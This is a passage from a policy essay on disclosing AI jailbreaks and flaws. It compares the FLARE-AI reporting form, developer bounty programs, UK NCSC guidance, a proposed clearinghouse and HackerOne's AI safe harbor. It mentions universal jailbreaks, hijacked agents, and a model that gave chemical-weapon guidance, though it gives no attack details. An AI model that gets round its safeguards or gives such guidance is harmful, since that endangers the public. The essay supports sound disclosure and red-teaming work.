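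The researcher also states any plans to publish. In the final step, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the three developers and probably to CERT/CC, which can coordinate a fix among several companies. It may also suggest public incident databases. The designers intend those databases to receive only public information while developers get the full technical details, but a cautious researcher would not send the report to the databases until the developers had blocked the jailbreak.

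The three companies' own reporting forms have a total of 17 or 18 required fields, while FLARE-AI has six. FLARE-AI saves even more work for a researcher who also wants to inform CERT/CC, whose form has another 13 required fields.

Each company decides how to handle the reports it receives. OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks and Google treats them as feedback, so the same jailbreak report could lead to a fix at one company and no action at another. FLARE-AI does not grade reports, pay for them or set a common publication date. A researcher who found a jailbreak through a private bounty might need the company's consent before sending it to anyone else.

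Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 fits this kind of reporting better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same terms, the three companies could coordinate a fix for a jailbreak reported to all of them.

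### The UK proposal and a clearinghouse

In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute suggested a more limited approach in which each developer runs its own program for safeguard bypasses such as jailbreaks. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the advice draws partly on the institute's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

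The two bodies recommend that a developer define the program's scope clearly, look for weaknesses itself and deal with the first ones it finds before opening the program to outsiders. They also recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing reports (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*). Microsoft already uses conversation IDs for Copilot in a similar way. Developers need mature security management before opening a program, or they might mishandle the reports they receive.

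The British advice and FLARE-AI differ most on scope. The NCSC and the institute want participants to know exactly what a program covers, while Longpre and colleagues want to accept everything at the start. Both could be right about their part of the process. A precise scope helps a skilled tester decide what to attack, but it doesn't help a user who comes across a wrong dose by chance. The two bodies left open how companies should handle attacks that transfer across models, a problem FLARE-AI partly addresses. If developers created the bypass programs, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to them.

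Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse, which would do much more than deliver reports. It would:

- accept jailbreak reports all year and check submitters' identities;
- grade each jailbreak against a shared standard, with help from outside specialists;
- notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo;
- pay rewards from a fund to which developers contribute, credit the researchers, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how quickly developers fixed them.

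Such an organization could settle the disagreements over severity that FLARE-AI leaves to each company. It would also be harder to create, because developers would have to pay for it and accept its judgments. The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks, some of them unfixed, so it would attract criminals and spies. FLARE-AI's designers limit this danger by not storing reports centrally, but this prevents them from building a complete record of flaws and how long repairs take.

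### Safe harbor for AI research

Easier reporting doesn't help researchers who are afraid to test a model. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., February 2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Whether a flaw is classed as a security or a safety issue may therefore affect a researcher's criminal liability as well as their chance of a reward.

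HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service. The company also promises to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. The safe harbor covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, so in principle it protects attempts to obtain both the fraudulent bank messages and the wrong dose.

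HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to its AI safe harbor. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which reports a program accepts, so a company could promise not to sue someone for testing jailbreaks and still reject every jailbreak they report.

The safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on three developers' models would need a safe harbor from each developer. HackerOne offers the framework to its own customers. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, so it might have to offer an equivalent safe harbor there.

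HackerOne says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. It says both sides should look to common practice among security researchers when they disagree. That practice is well developed for conventional software but offers less guidance on questions such as how many dangerous answers someone may collect to prove that a jailbreak is universal.

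The most likely penalty for people who test a model through their own account is probably a ban rather than a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. HackerOne's announcement doesn't make clear whether the exemption from some terms of service would prevent a ban. An automated system that detects fraud-related prompts may also close an account before anyone checks whether its owner is a researcher.

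### How the rules affect researchers

The best evidence for a single channel is that many AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues they did not know about the available channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Researchers had also asked the team several times where to report a flaw affecting more than one developer. However, the paper does not give the number who were unaware, and people who contact experts on reporting may not be typical.

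Reports can also go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he couldn't tell whether anyone had read his report. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular answer.

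Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which conventional bug hunters had similar complaints about slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. The closest equivalent for AI is FLARE-AI's consultation, in which security researchers used a prototype to report flaws they had already found. Those sessions improved the form, but the team did not design them to measure how company definitions affect what people report.

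Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks appear on social media, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find them choose to publish on X. Both papers link this to poor reporting channels. The inference is plausible, but neither paper counts the posts or surveys posters about their reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that some dissatisfied researchers publish to gain attention, retaliate or force a rapid fix. A better channel would probably have less effect on people who want attention than on those who want the flaw fixed.

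Companies' rules also give researchers a reason to reword reports. Companies accept data access flaws much more consistently than jailbreaks, so someone who has hijacked an agent may describe the result as stolen data. This can help if it leads the researcher to demonstrate a real leak, but it can also encourage exaggeration. Longpre and colleagues consulted both security researchers and bounty platforms but report no case of someone rewording a finding to get paid, so for now this is a reasonable prediction based on the incentives.

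Evidence of work that people never did is harder to find. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that fear of losing their accounts or hurting their chances of a job at an AI company discourages researchers from tackling certain problems. His account is informed but not neutral, because he supports a safe harbor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone on Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought its confidentiality agreement "a lot to ask". One comment doesn't show how many skilled people stayed away.

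Piao and colleagues studied companies' policies, so they couldn't determine what researchers would have reported under different rules. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect of FLARE-AI on reporting rates to future research. A useful study could involve asking researchers to list every flaw they found over six months, including those they didn't report, and give their reasons. Submission counts alone would omit the unreported flaws. The study could then compare the answers of researchers who tested systems from companies with broad rules and those who tested systems from companies with narrow ones.

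### Would a single channel overwhelm developers?

An easy reporting form could attract many poor reports. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute warn that handling reports of safeguard bypasses could take a lot of staff time, and Google already has trouble with duplicate reports. Sending each report to several organizations could multiply the work. If 1,000 invalid reports each went to ten organizations, their staff would have to review 10,000 copies.

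Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical jailbreak reports could overwhelm the system. They suggested using software to group duplicates by meaning rather than exact wording. This might also merge attacks that sound alike but need different fixes. A clearinghouse would help more, since its staff could check each report once on behalf of all developers.

FLARE-AI offers no money, so its supporters could reply that it gives people less reason to submit rubbish. This is probably true of people who send dozens of reports hoping for a reward. It applies less to people who want attention or sincerely believe a chatbot's claim that they have found a serious flaw.

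Machine-written reports make the problem worse. The project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty because of low-quality AI submissions, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A language model can fill in FLARE-AI's fields as easily as it can write an email, and a completed form may make an invented flaw look more convincing.

Structured reports are also easier to test automatically. Cattell and colleagues proposed checking automatically whether a reported flaw is real. For a jailbreak, a program could run the submitted prompt 50 times on the named model and pass the report to a person only if it worked. This would filter out many false reports, whoever wrote them, but it would help less with an agent that misbehaved once during a long task, or with a bias that appears only across thousands of answers.

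Some companies require researchers to disclose that they used AI to write a report, but dishonest submitters can ignore the rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's identity checks would make it easier to block people who repeatedly send false reports. But the checks would also deter some of the people whom anonymous reporting is meant to protect, such as an employee who finds a flaw in their own company's product.

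A shared entry point can feed separate queues, which addresses the **security triage** objection that specialists would have to read complaints about offensive jokes while an urgent data leak waited. FLARE-AI can direct reports to a company's security, privacy, safeguards or user support teams according to the reporter's answers. Some reports will probably go to the wrong team, because a user who sees a strange response from a model may not realize that an attacker caused it through a web page. Companies would therefore still need someone to check reports outside the security queue for signs of an attack.

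Developers may also have a legal reason not to join a voluntary system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that records of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". When a report also goes to CERT/CC, there is a copy the developer doesn't control, which is useful to the public but could make companies less willing to take part. Smaller developers may not have the staff to connect their own systems to FLARE-AI or to handle the reports it delivers.
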